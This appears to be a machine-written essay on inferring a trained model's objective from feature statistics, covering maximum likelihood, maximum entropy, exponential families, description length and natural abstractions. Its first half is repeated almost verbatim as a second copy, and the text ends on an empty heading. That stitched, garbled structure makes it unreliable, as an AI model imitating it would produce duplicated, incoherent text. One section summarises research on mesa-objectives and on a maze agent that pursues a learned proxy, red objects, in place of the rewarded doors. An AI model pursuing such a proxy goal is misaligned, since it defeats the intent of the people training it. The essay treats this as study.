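# Inferring what a trained model is optimised for from its feature statistics

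## What does it mean for a trained model to match statistics?

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a probabilistic model to data. The model assigns a probability to every possible output, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the probability of all the examples together as high as possible. Statisticians fit small models this way, and developers of large language models use the same criterion to train networks to predict the next word.

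A model fitted by maximum likelihood comes to share certain averages with its data. In a class of models called exponential families, the match is exact and those averages determine every probability in the model. It might be possible to infer what the model is optimised for from these averages, because the fitted parameters closely resemble a utility function, with larger values for the properties that the outputs tend to have. Whether this works depends on what "optimised for" means and on how much of the mathematics still holds for deep networks, whose features change during training.

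### Features and their averages

A feature is a function that assigns a number to an output, an input or an internal state of a model. The lecture notes *Features and Maximum Entropy Models* (Roweis, 2004) use English spelling as an example. There are 26³ = 17,576 three-letter strings, so a model with no simplifying assumptions has 17,575 free parameters, one fewer than the number of strings because the probabilities must sum to 1. But English readers already know that "ing" is common and "zzz" is not. We can therefore define features such as one that equals 1 on "ing" and 0 on every other string, or one that equals 1 on any string ending in "ed" and 0 otherwise. Each feature has a weight that raises or lowers the probability of the strings where it equals 1. With K features, the model has K parameters and still assigns a probability to all 17,576 strings.

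Written out, with φ(x) for the list of feature values of an output x and θ for the list of weights, the model is

p(x) = exp(θ·φ(x)) / Z(θ)

Here θ·φ(x) is the weighted sum θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·φ(x)) over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a fixed choice of features, the distributions of this form make up an exponential family. Statisticians also call the weights natural parameters. Normal distributions form an exponential family with features x and x², and many other textbook distributions also belong to exponential families.

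A feature statistic is the average of a feature φ over some distribution. E_data[φ] is its average over the data, and E_model[φ] is its average over the model's own outputs.

Suppose a company has recorded 100 replies to its customers, of which 60 are polite and long, 20 are polite and short, 10 are impolite and long, and 10 are impolite and short. One feature equals 1 for a polite reply and 0 otherwise, and another equals 1 for a long reply and 0 otherwise. Their averages over the data are 0.8 and 0.7.

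### Why maximum likelihood matches the averages

The likelihood of a data set is the probability that the model gives to it. Taking the logarithm turns a product over examples into a sum, and dividing by the number of examples gives the average log-likelihood:

L(θ) = θ·E_data[φ] − log Z(θ)

The data enter this expression only through E_data[φ], so for a given family, nothing else about the data affects the fit. Statisticians therefore call these averages sufficient statistics. Suppose another company's hundred replies split 70, 10, 0 and 20 across the same four kinds. Its averages are also 0.8 and 0.7, so it ends up with the same model, which produces impolite long replies 14% of the time even though the second company never sent one.

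To find the best weights, differentiate L with respect to one weight θᵢ. The first term contributes E_data[φᵢ]. For the second, the derivative of log Z is

(1/Z) Σₓ φᵢ(x) exp(θ·φ(x)) = Σₓ p(x) φᵢ(x) = E_model[φᵢ]

and so

∂L/∂θᵢ = E_data[φᵢ] − E_model[φᵢ]

The gradient of L is the difference between each feature's average in the data and its average under the model. It is zero exactly when the two averages agree for every feature, which is called moment matching. The second derivatives of log Z are the covariances of the features under the model, so L is a concave function of the weights and any local maximum is a global one.

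In the example, both weights start at zero. The four kinds of reply then have probability 0.25 each, the model's two averages are 0.5 and 0.5, and the gradient is (0.3, 0.2). A step of size 1 along the gradient moves the weights to 0.3 and 0.2 and the averages to about 0.574 and 0.550, which leaves gaps of 0.226 and 0.150. Further steps close the gaps. Here one can also solve for the end point directly. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, politeness and length are independent under the model, and the probability of a polite reply is exp(θ₁)/(1 + exp(θ₁)). Setting that to 0.8 gives θ₁ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.386. Similarly, θ₂ = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) = 0.847.

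| Reply | Share of the data | Weighted sum θ·φ | Probability in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, long | 0.60 | 2.234 | 0.56 |
| Polite, short | 0.20 | 1.386 | 0.24 |
| Impolite, long | 0.10 | 0.847 | 0.14 |
| Impolite, short | 0.10 | 0 | 0.06 |

The model matches both averages but gets all four individual probabilities wrong. In the data, 75% of polite replies and 50% of impolite ones are long, while in the model 70% of each are long. No feature measures the link between politeness and length, so no component of the gradient pushes the model towards it. A claim that a model "matches the statistics of its data" is therefore incomplete unless it names the features.

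If all hundred replies had been polite, the required average would be 1, which no finite weight can produce, so the fit would keep improving as θ₁ grew towards infinity. The solution is then a limit of exponential-family models but not itself one, as a footnote in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing* (Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra, 1996) explains. The weights can also fail to be unique when features are redundant. If we add a feature that equals 1 for impolite replies, we can raise the weights on "polite" and "impolite" by the same amount without changing any probability, so the fitted distribution is still unique.

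### The same model from maximum entropy

So far the exponential form was an assumption. There is another route on which it comes out as a result.

More than one distribution has the averages 0.8 for politeness and 0.7 for length. If the probability of a polite long reply is t, then polite short replies must have probability 0.8 − t, impolite long ones 0.7 − t, and impolite short ones t − 0.5. Every t from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a distribution with both averages, so the averages alone don't determine which one it is. The data's own distribution has t = 0.6.

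Berger and his co-authors faced the same difficulty in machine translation. They wanted to model how an expert translates the English word "in" into French, and they started with the single fact that the expert always picks one of five phrases (dans, en, à, au cours de, pendant). A model that always predicts "dans" fits that fact, and so does one that splits its probability evenly between "pendant" and "à". Either choice is hard to defend because it requires assuming far more about the expert than anyone knows. They recommend the most uniform distribution that fits the facts, which at this stage gives each phrase a probability of one fifth.

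Entropy, H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x), measures how uniform a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest, at log n, when n outcomes are equally likely. The physicist E. T. Jaynes made the general case for maximising entropy in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), arguing that the maximum-entropy distribution is the least biased estimate that the available information allows.

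Finding that distribution is a constrained optimisation problem, and Lagrange multipliers solve it. Attach a multiplier θᵢ to the requirement that feature i has the average αᵢ, and a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1:

H(p) + Σᵢ θᵢ (E_p[φᵢ] − αᵢ) + μ (Σₓ p(x) − 1)

Differentiate with respect to the probability of one output x and set the result to zero:

−log p(x) − 1 + θ·φ(x) + μ = 0

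Solving for p(x) gives exp(θ·φ(x)) times a constant, which must be 1/Z(θ) for the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the exponential family again, and each weight is now the multiplier of its own constraint. Textbooks such as *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) explicitly identify the weights with the multipliers.

Because each weight is a multiplier, it measures how much the highest attainable entropy changes when its constraint moves a little. If the required share of polite replies rises from 0.80 to 0.81, that entropy falls by about 0.014, which is roughly the weight, 1.386, times the change of 0.01. The larger the weight, the more entropy falls when the requirement is tightened further. A weight of zero means that the requirement doesn't lower the entropy at all, because the most spread-out distribution would have met it anyway.

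We can check the agreement by hand for the customer replies. The entropy is highest where t(t − 0.5) = (0.8 − t)(0.7 − t), which gives t = 0.56, as in the table. The two methods must agree because, as Berger and colleagues show, their problems are duals of each other. Maximum entropy is a search among the distributions that meet the constraints, maximum likelihood is an unconstrained search among lists of weights, and both lead to the same model. The optimal values also agree, up to sign. The fitted model's entropy is 1.111 (in natural-log units), and its average log-likelihood on the data is −1.111.

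### How far the fitted model is from the data

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another:

KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is the average log-probability lost by using the model p on outputs that come from q. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it generally changes if they are swapped. Maximum likelihood picks the member of the exponential family with the smallest KL(data‖model). Maximum entropy picks the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the uniform distribution among those with the right averages.

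Roweis gives an identity that ties these together and resembles Pythagoras's theorem. For the example it reads

KL(data‖uniform) = KL(data‖fit) + KL(fit‖uniform)
0.297 = 0.022 + 0.275

The difference between the recorded replies and four equally likely outcomes has two parts. The two averages account for 0.275, and the link between politeness and length, which the features miss, accounts for the remaining 0.022. Missing that link is probably a small loss for predicting replies, but it would matter a good deal to somebody who wanted to know whether length counts as good in itself in these replies or only as part of being polite.

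### Who chooses the features?

Neither derivation specifies which features to use. Berger and colleagues describe the maximum-entropy principle as a recipe for combining constraints and treat choosing the constraints as a separate problem, which they call critical because there can be millions of candidates.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi puts the point more harshly in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006). A data analyst normally has every individual observation, so reducing them to a few averages is already an assumption, one that rules out every model in which those averages are not sufficient. A physicist studying a gas, by contrast, has only a few bulk measurements. Shalizi also warns that a terrible model can match the averages. In some exponential families of random graphs, the fitted distribution has two separate peaks and the data's average lies between them, where the model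 puts almost no probability. The model would therefore almost never produce a graph like the observed one, even though its expectations match the data and its entropy and likelihood are both at their maximum.

I find no good answer to this in the maximum-entropy literature itself, and for inferring objectives it is the objection to remember.

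## What does it mean for a trained model to match statistics?

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a probabilistic model to data. The model assigns a probability to every possible output, and training adjusts its parameters to maximise the joint probability of the examples in the data. Statisticians fit small models this way, and developers of large language models use the same criterion when training a network to predict the next word.

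A model fitted by maximum likelihood comes to share certain averages with its data. For exponential families, a well-understood class of models, the match is exact and those averages determine every probability in the model. It might be possible to infer what a model is optimised for from these averages, because the fitted parameters look a lot like a utility function, with larger numbers on the properties that the outputs tend to have. Whether this inference is justified depends on what "optimised for" means and on how much of the mathematics holds for deep networks, whose features change during training.

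### Features and their averages

A feature is a function that assigns a number to an output, an input or an internal state of a model. *Features and Maximum Entropy Models* (Roweis, 2004), a set of lecture notes, uses English spelling as an example. A model of three-letter strings with no simplifying assumptions needs a probability for each of the 26³ = 17,576 strings, which takes 17,575 free parameters because the probabilities must sum to 1. But English readers already know that "ing" is common and "zzz" is not. So one can define a feature that equals 1 on "ing" and 0 on every other string, another that equals 1 on any string ending in "ed", and so on, and give each feature a weight that raises or lowers the probability of the strings where it is active. With K features the model has K parameters, and it still assigns a probability to all 17,576 strings.

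Written out, with φ(x) for the list of feature values of an output x and θ for the list of weights, the model is

p(x) = exp(θ·φ(x)) / Z(θ)

Here θ·φ(x) is the weighted sum θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·φ(x)) over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a fixed choice of features, the distributions of this form make up an exponential family. Statisticians call the weights natural parameters. Many textbook distributions have this form, including the normal distribution, whose features are x and x².

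A feature statistic is the average of a feature φ over some distribution. E_data[φ] is the average over the data, and E_model[φ] is the average over the model's own outputs.

Suppose a company has recorded 100 replies to its customers. Sixty are polite and long, twenty are polite and short, ten are impolite and long, and ten are impolite and short. One feature equals 1 for a polite reply and 0 otherwise, and the other equals 1 for a long reply and 0 otherwise. Their averages over the data are 0.8 and 0.7.

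### Why maximum likelihood matches the averages

The likelihood of a data set is the probability that the model gives to it. Taking the logarithm turns a product over examples into a sum, and dividing by the number of examples gives the average log-likelihood:

L(θ) = θ·E_data[φ] − log Z(θ)

This expression depends on the data only through E_data[φ], so, given the family, nothing else about the data affects the fit. Statisticians therefore call these averages sufficient statistics. A second company whose hundred replies split 70, 10, 0 and 20 across the same four kinds would also have averages of 0.8 and 0.7, so it would end up with the same model. That model produces impolite long replies 14% of the time, although the second company never sent one.

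To find the best weights, differentiate L with respect to one weight θᵢ. The first term contributes E_data[φᵢ]. For the second, the derivative of log Z is

(1/Z) Σₓ φᵢ(x) exp(θ·φ(x)) = Σₓ p(x) φᵢ(x) = E_model[φᵢ]

and so

∂L/∂θᵢ = E_data[φᵢ] − E_model[φᵢ]

The gradient of L with respect to each weight is the difference between the corresponding feature's average in the data and its average under the model. The gradient is zero exactly when these averages agree for every feature, a condition called moment matching. The second derivatives of log Z are the covariances of the features under the model, so L is a concave function of the weights and any local maximum is also a global maximum.

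In the customer-reply example, both weights start at zero, so the four kinds of reply each have probability 0.25, the model's two averages are both 0.5, and the gradient is (0.3, 0.2). A step of size 1 along the gradient moves the weights to 0.3 and 0.2 and the averages to about 0.574 and 0.550, leaving gaps of 0.226 and 0.150 that further steps close. One can also solve for the final weights directly. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the model treats politeness and length as independent, and its probability of a polite reply is exp(θ₁)/(1 + exp(θ₁)). Setting this to 0.8 gives θ₁ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Similarly, θ₂ = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847.

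| Reply | Share of the data | Weighted sum θ·φ | Probability in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, long | 0.60 | 2.234 | 0.56 |
| Polite, short | 0.20 | 1.386 | 0.24 |
| Impolite, long | 0.10 | 0.847 | 0.14 |
| Impolite, short | 0.10 | 0 | 0.06 |

The model matches the overall shares of polite replies and long replies, but it gives the wrong probability to each of the four combinations of politeness and length. In the data, 75% of polite replies and 50% of impolite ones are long, whereas in the model 70% of each are long. No feature measures the link between politeness and length, so no component of the gradient pushes the model towards it. The claim that a model "matches the statistics of its data" is therefore incomplete unless it names the features.

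Matching the averages does not always give finite or unique weights. If all hundred replies had been polite, the required average would be 1, which no finite weight can produce, so the best θ₁ would be infinite. *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing* (Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra, 1996) treats this case as a limit of exponential-family models. Redundant features leave the fitted distribution unique but allow many sets of weights. For example, if a second feature equals 1 for impolite replies, raising the weights on "polite" and "impolite" by the same amount changes no probabilities.

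### The same model from maximum entropy

The derivation above assumed the exponential form. A different route produces that form as a result.

Many distributions have the same two averages, 0.8 for polite replies and 0.7 for long ones. If t is the probability of a polite long reply, then polite short replies have probability 0.8 − t, impolite long ones 0.7 − t, and impolite short ones t − 0.5. Every t from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a distribution with both averages, and the data's own distribution has t = 0.6.

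Berger and colleagues met the same difficulty in machine translation. They wanted to model how an expert translates the English word "in" into French, and began with the single fact that the expert always picks one of five phrases (dans, en, à, au cours de, pendant). A model that always predicts "dans" fits that fact, and so does one that splits its probability evenly between "pendant" and "à". Both are hard to defend, because nobody yet knows how often the expert picks each phrase. They advise choosing the most uniform distribution that fits the facts, which at this stage gives each phrase a probability of one fifth.

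Entropy, H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x), measures how uniform a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n outcomes are equally likely. Jaynes (1957) argued in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* that, in general, the maximum-entropy distribution is the least biased estimate that the available information allows.

Finding that distribution is a constrained optimisation problem, and Lagrange multipliers solve it. Attach a multiplier θᵢ to the requirement that feature i has the average αᵢ, and a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1:

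H(p) + Σᵢ θᵢ (E_p[φᵢ] − αᵢ) + μ (Σₓ p(x) − 1)

Differentiate with respect to the probability of one output x and set the result to zero:

−log p(x) − 1 + θ·φ(x) + μ = 0

Solving for p(x) gives exp(θ·φ(x)) times a constant, which must be 1/Z(θ) for the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the exponential family again, and each weight is now the multiplier of its own constraint. Textbooks such as *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) explicitly identify the weights with these multipliers.

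Each weight, as a multiplier, measures how much the highest attainable entropy changes when its constraint moves slightly. For example, raising the required share of polite replies from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers that maximum by about 0.014, which is roughly the weight, 1.386, times the change of 0.01. The larger the weight, the more entropy is lost by tightening the requirement further. A requirement with zero weight doesn't lower the entropy at all, because the most spread-out distribution would have met it anyway.

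For the customer replies, one can check by hand that maximum entropy and maximum likelihood give the same model. The entropy is highest where t(t − 0.5) = (0.8 − t)(0.7 − t), which gives t = 0.56, the figure in the table. The two methods must agree because they solve dual problems, as Berger and colleagues explain. Maximum entropy searches among the distributions that meet the constraints, while maximum likelihood searches over all lists of weights, without constraints. The fitted model's entropy is 1.111 (in natural-log units), and its average log-likelihood on the data is the negative of that, −1.111.

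### How far the fitted model is from the data

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another:

KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is the average log-probability lost by using the model p instead of q on outputs that come from q. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. Maximum likelihood picks the member of the exponential family with the smallest KL(data‖model). Maximum entropy picks the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the uniform distribution among those with the right averages.

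Roweis gives an identity that ties these together and resembles Pythagoras's theorem. For the customer replies it reads

KL(data‖uniform) = KL(data‖fit) + KL(fit‖uniform)

0.297 = 0.022 + 0.275

The recorded replies differ from four equally likely outcomes by 0.297, and the two averages account for 0.275 of that. The remaining 0.022 comes from the link between politeness and length, which the features miss. Missing this link probably makes predictions of replies only slightly worse, but it would matter a good deal to somebody who wanted to know whether the company valued length in itself or only in polite replies.

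### Who chooses the features?

Neither derivation determines which features to use. Berger and colleagues explain that the maximum-entropy principle is a recipe for combining constraints, and that choosing the constraints is a separate problem. They call this problem critical because there can be millions of candidates.

Shalizi (2006) argues in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* that a data analyst normally has every individual observation, unlike a physicist studying a gas, who has only a few bulk measurements. Reducing the observations to a few averages is therefore already an assumption, because it rules out every model in which those averages are not sufficient statistics. A model can also match the averages and still be terrible. In some exponential families of random graphs, the fitted distribution has two separate peaks, and the data's average lies between them, where the model puts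 almost no probability. The model would essentially never produce a graph like the observed one, even though entropy and likelihood are both at their maximum.

Shalizi notes that any single distribution f can be made a maximum-entropy solution by choosing log f as the feature. This is valid but uninformative. It also illustrates a risk of inferring objectives from feature statistics, because the inferred objective will be expressed in terms of whichever features the researcher chose.

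Maximum likelihood does not require an exponential family. *Toward a `Standard Model' of Machine Learning* (2021) states it for any probabilistic model, including a neural network, and introduces its duality with maximum entropy only for exponential families.

### Three senses of "optimised for"

The claim that the fitted reply model "is optimised for politeness" could mean at least three things. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides most of the distinctions needed to separate them.

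The training objective, also called the "base objective", is the loss or reward that the training procedure optimises. For the reply model, it is the average log-likelihood of the hundred recorded replies. Politeness enters this objective only as a property of most of those replies.

An implicit objective is a utility or reward function that nobody wrote down and under which the model's behaviour would be soft-optimal, meaning that each output has probability proportional to exp(utility / temperature). A lower temperature favours high-utility outputs more strongly. The reply model has such an objective almost by construction, with a utility of 1.386 for politeness plus 0.847 for length, at temperature 1. Hubinger and colleagues' nearest concept is the "behavioral objective", which they define as the reward function that a perfect form of inverse reinforcement learning would infer from observed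 behaviour. They concede that on this definition even a bottle cap has an objective, namely to do exactly what bottle caps do. The log f trick likewise gives any model an objective, which is to produce the outputs it already produces.

A model's internal goal, if it has one, is an aim represented inside the model that causes its choices. Hubinger and colleagues study a specific kind, the "mesa-objective", which exists when a trained model itself searches over possible outputs or plans and scores them against a criterion stored inside it. People designed the bottle cap to hold water in, but the cap does no searching. Input-output behaviour doesn't establish whether a system searches, because that depends on its internal workings. In the reply model, for example, one program could store the four probabilities and draw from them, while another could store the two weights, score every possible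 reply and favour the high scores. Only the scoring program looks anything like a search against a stored criterion, but we couldn't tell the programs apart from their replies, however many we recorded.

The senses differ in practice when the situation changes. In an example from the same paper, an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward throughout training. In a new maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent may head for a door or for a red object. Although training rewarded reaching doors, the trained agent's actions depend on what it learned and no longer on the reward.

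### What was GPT-3's training objective?

For language models, even the training objective is less clear than it looks, although somebody wrote it down. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues, introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, lists several candidates. The objective might be to predict the next word, or to predict it on the assumption that the text is typical internet text from 2019. The assumption might instead be that the text is a random draw from the training data set, with the sampling weights that the developers used. A stricter variant excludes any passages that GPT-3 was never trained on.

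These candidates differ in which distribution E_data refers to. "Predict the next word" doesn't specify a distribution, so it fixes no feature averages. "Typical internet text" makes the target a set of population averages that nobody has measured and that the training set only estimates. The weighted draw from the training set is the distribution used to compute the gradient.

One reply in the discussion of GPT-3's base objective accepted the weighted draw as the correct answer, and also accepted the awkward consequence that there is no fact about how well GPT-3 meets its objective on a prompt outside the training data. One can ask what training signal it would have received if the developers had trained it on that prompt, but they never did. The original post had raised this concern, because the definition seems to rule out the possibility that a model scores well on its objective in training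 and badly afterwards. Another reply called this the wrong question, and preferred to ask what kind of model the developers hoped to get and why training should be expected to produce it.

The reply that accepted the weighted draw seems right about the training signal, and the same holds for the company's hundred replies. Suppose all of them went to customers who wrote in English. The averages 0.8 and 0.7 then describe only those replies. If a customer now writes in Portuguese, the training objective has no target for how often the answer should be polite. Saying that the model is optimised to be polite four times in five there too adds an assumption.

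## When do matched statistics amount to an objective?

The fitted reply model is soft-optimal for a utility that assigns 1.386 to politeness plus 0.847 to length. A good argument for taking that utility seriously is that the model's distribution exactly solves a decision problem.

### The decision problem that a fitted model solves

Suppose somebody can choose any distribution q over outputs. They want a high average utility, but they also gain from keeping their choices spread out, at a rate set by a temperature T. Their score is

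J(q) = E_q[u] + T·H(q)

Let p(x) = exp(u(x)/T)/Z, the soft-optimal distribution for u. Taking logarithms gives u(x) = T log p(x) + T log Z, and substituting this into J gives

J(q) = T log Z − T·KL(q‖p)

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so p alone has the highest score. An exponential-family model is the case u = θ·φ with T = 1. So if maximum likelihood gives finite weights, the fitted distribution is soft-optimal for a weighted sum of the features.

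For the customer replies, with the fitted weights as the utility, four ways of replying score as follows.

| Way of replying | Average utility | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always polite and long | 2.234 | 0 | 2.234 |
| All four kinds equally often | 1.117 | 1.386 | 2.503 |
| As in the recorded replies | 1.702 | 1.089 | 2.791 |
| As in the fitted model | 1.702 | 1.111 | 2.813 |

The company's recorded replies have the same average utility as the fitted model, because the feature averages agree, but their entropy is 0.022 lower. This difference is the KL divergence between the replies and the model. So the replies aren't quite soft-optimal for the utility we inferred from them.

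As T falls towards zero, the soft-optimal distribution concentrates on the best output, and as T grows it approaches the uniform distribution. Ortega et al. (2015) treat single-step decisions with a variational principle of this kind and recover classical decision rules, such as Expectimax and Minimax, as limit cases. We can't infer T from the probabilities alone, because doubling both the utility and the temperature leaves them unchanged. Adding a constant to the utility also leaves them unchanged, so even in this ideal case we can learn only u/T, up to an additive constant.

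### Utility as description length

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, reached a similar equivalence from coding theory. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), he considered an agent that changes the world so that a fixed code can describe it briefly. His example uses a model of the world in which there is probably a house. An efficient code for that model gives short descriptions to worlds with a house and long ones to worlds with piles of lumber, so a builder who turns lumber into a house shortens the world's description.

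An optimal code for a distribution m spends −log m(x) on outcome x (in bits, if the logarithm has base 2). Given any utility function u on a finite set of outcomes, choose a positive number α and set m(x) = exp(αu(x))/Z. If the agent's actions produce the distribution p, the average description length is

E_p[−log m] = log Z − α·E_p[u]

Shortening the description is therefore the same as raising expected utility. The converse also holds, because any distribution m defines a utility function, log m.

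Measured in bits, each weight in the reply model is the amount by which its feature shortens a reply's code. This is log₂ 4 = 2 bits for politeness and log₂(7/3) ≈ 1.22 bits for length.

There is a gap between this result and soft-optimality, though. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that an agent with a free choice of p would put all its probability on the single best outcome. For the customer replies, that means always sending a polite long reply, at 0.84 bits each, while the fitted model averages 1.60 bits. One can see why by splitting the description length in two:

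E_p[−log m] = H(p) + KL(p‖m)

An agent that can lower the entropy will do so. If the entropy is fixed, only the KL term is left to minimise, and Wentworth reads the optimisation as making the world look as much as possible like m. With the entropy held at 1.60 bits, the fitted reply model is the unique best choice. So a soft-optimal model behaves like a utility maximiser that can't reduce its own randomness.

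It's less clear what the bits measure. Another commenter, localdeity, imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and a person who dislikes a randomly chosen quarter of them. Satisfying that person shortens the description only from 100 bits to 99.58, however strongly they feel. Wentworth considered this an advantage of the definition, since such a person is easy to satisfy. Localdeity then proposed ten heavy rocks in a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes. Putting the rocks in the top row narrows the possibilities as much as putting them in the bottom row, but takes far more work. Wentworth answered that the energy for lifting the rocks has other uses, and that a full description has to include those uses.

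I think localdeity's examples are a useful warning against reading weights as values. A weight of two bits for politeness measures how sharply the model's replies concentrate on polite ones. It doesn't distinguish a strong preference for politeness from a weak one that is easy to satisfy.

Wentworth also stressed in the comments that m isn't the optimiser's own model of the world, and that there need not be an optimiser. The equivalence can supply an implicit objective, but it isn't evidence of an internal goal.

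### Could the world supply the features?

So far the researcher has chosen the features. Wentworth's work on "natural abstractions" might have removed that choice. In episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI alignment research, he described an abstraction as the small amount of information about a system that reaches distant observers after noise has wiped out the rest. If that is right, observers with quite different goals should arrive at the same summaries.

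The link to maximum entropy comes from the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Suppose we measure the same thing repeatedly and independently, and a summary of fixed size contains everything relevant in the measurements, however many we take. Under some regularity conditions, the theorem implies that the measurements come from an exponential family. With normally distributed noise, for example, the mean and standard deviation are enough. Wentworth extended the theorem from repeated measurements to large causal graphs and concluded that abstractions should generally use exponential families. The summary statistics would then be the features, and the structure of the world would determine them.

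Exponential families maximise entropy under constraints on expected values. Other kinds of constraint are easy to imagine, and he admitted that he could not explain why this kind keeps turning up.

Support for the conjecture has since weakened. Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the programme in *Natural Abstractions* and proved a version of the generalised theorem, which states that if a sparsely connected system has a low-dimensional sufficient statistic, all but a limited set of its variables follow an exponential-family form. But the step from natural abstractions to maximum entropy depended on a proof that Wentworth told them was wrong. He put the chance that the whole statement is false at 80%. They also note that all the definitions then available depended on how one divides a system into variables, which brings back much of the original problem.

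Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take an approach that doesn't rely on exponential families. They imagine two agents who make identical predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. One agent can guarantee that its variable is a function of the other's exactly when its variable meets two conditions. The observations must be independent given the variable (mediation), and each observation alone must be enough to work out the variable (redundancy). Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Chunks of the gas that are far apart have the same temperature, and their detailed states are independent given that temperature.

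The customer replies have no such variable. All four combinations of politeness and length occur, so only a constant can be worked out exactly from politeness alone and also from length alone, and a constant can't explain why the two are correlated. I see no reason to expect most features of interest in a trained model to have such a variable either, although the theorem does have an approximate version.

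### Every distribution has a utility

Shalizi's log f trick makes any strictly positive distribution soft-optimal for its own log-probability, so no behaviour could refute the claim that a model is soft-optimal for some unspecified objective.

A claim with a short list of features is different, because it excludes most distributions. With only "polite" and "long", the model must treat politeness and length as independent, which means that

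p(polite, long) × p(impolite, short) = p(polite, short) × p(impolite, long)

In the data, the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.02. A likelihood-ratio test on the hundred replies gives a statistic of 2 × 100 × 0.0224 = 4.5, and chance would produce a value that large only about 3% of the time. So the claim that the company values politeness and length separately, and nothing else, is testable, and the data are moderate evidence against it.

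Now add a third feature, equal to 1 when a reply is both polite and long. Its average in the data is 0.6. Four probabilities that sum to 1 have three degrees of freedom, so three features can fit them exactly. Taking impolite short replies as the zero point, the weights are

- polite: ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693
- long: ln(0.1/0.1) = 0
- polite and long: ln(0.6 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1)) = ln 3 = 1.099

| Reply | Share of the data | Utility with two features | Utility with three features |
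|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, long | 0.60 | 2.234 | 1.792 |
| Polite, short | 0.20 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| Impolite, long | 0.10 | 0.847 | 0 |
| Impolite, short | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The model still matches the average of "long" at 0.7, but the weight on "long" has dropped from 0.847 to zero. Once we require 80% of replies to be polite and 60% to be both polite and long, the most spread-out distribution splits the impolite replies evenly between long and short, so 70% of all replies are long even without a requirement on length. Adding that requirement doesn't reduce the entropy, so its weight should be zero if weights are multipliers.

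Under both models, 70% of replies are long. Someone using the two-feature model would conclude that the company values length for its own sake, while someone using the three-feature model would conclude that it values length only in polite replies. A matched average is therefore not evidence that the feature is part of the utility.

The zero weight on length depends on how we code the features. Suppose we write polite as +1 and impolite as −1, long as +1 and short as −1, and use their product as the third feature. The fitted probabilities stay the same, but the weights become 0.621 for politeness, 0.275 for length and 0.275 for the product. The differences in utility between replies also stay the same. The distribution determines these differences, given a temperature and the assumption that all four kinds of reply are equally available, but we can largely choose how to divide the utility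 among features.

### What counts as having no preference?

Which distribution is uniform, and so has the highest entropy, depends on how we divide up the options. The reply model treats the four kinds of reply as the basic options. But suppose the staff choose from 100 templates, of which 70 are long and 30 are short, and half of each group are polite. Somebody who picked templates at random would send long replies 70% of the time.

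To allow for this, give each kind of reply a starting probability b(x), called a base measure:

p(x) = b(x) exp(θ·φ(x)) / Z(θ)

The model now maximises E[θ·φ] − KL(p‖b), which penalises moving away from b instead of moving away from uniform. Refitting the two-feature model with b equal to the shares of templates gives the same four probabilities, 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06, and the same weight on politeness, 1.386. The weight on length falls to zero, because the share of long templates in the library already matches the 70% of replies that are long.

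So "the company likes long replies" and "most of the company's templates are long" fit the recorded replies equally well, and we could only tell them apart by knowing what is in the template library. For continuous outputs there is no obvious default for b, since a distribution that is uniform over length isn't uniform over the logarithm of length. The problem is easier for fine-tuned language models, because the model they started from can serve as b.

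In image modelling, Coughlan and Yuille study this effect as the "g-factor". It relates distributions over image features to distributions over images, just as the template counts relate kinds of reply to templates. It depends on the choice of features and on how finely one divides the image and its brightness levels, but not on the training images. Coughlan and Yuille use it to analyse the parameters learned by maximum likelihood, which therefore partly reflect how many images share each set of feature values.

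### Whose objective is it?

Once we fix the features and the base measure, the politeness weight of 1.386 contains the same information as the average of 0.8. The weights summarise the data as much as they describe the fitted model, and any process that produced replies with those averages would have led to the same weights.

A model fitted by matching statistics can have an implicit objective even when the process that produced the data has no preferences. For example, the states of a gas at a fixed temperature follow the Boltzmann distribution, an exponential family whose feature is energy. A model with that feature, fitted to samples of the gas, will have a negative weight on energy. The fitted model is soft-optimal for low energy, and in that sense low energy is its implicit objective.

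To infer what the company's staff value from matching averages, we must also assume that they chose among the replies roughly soft-optimally and for the sake of these features. Inferring an internal goal of the model requires evidence about how it computes its outputs, which matching averages doesn't provide.

### Choosing features by entropy

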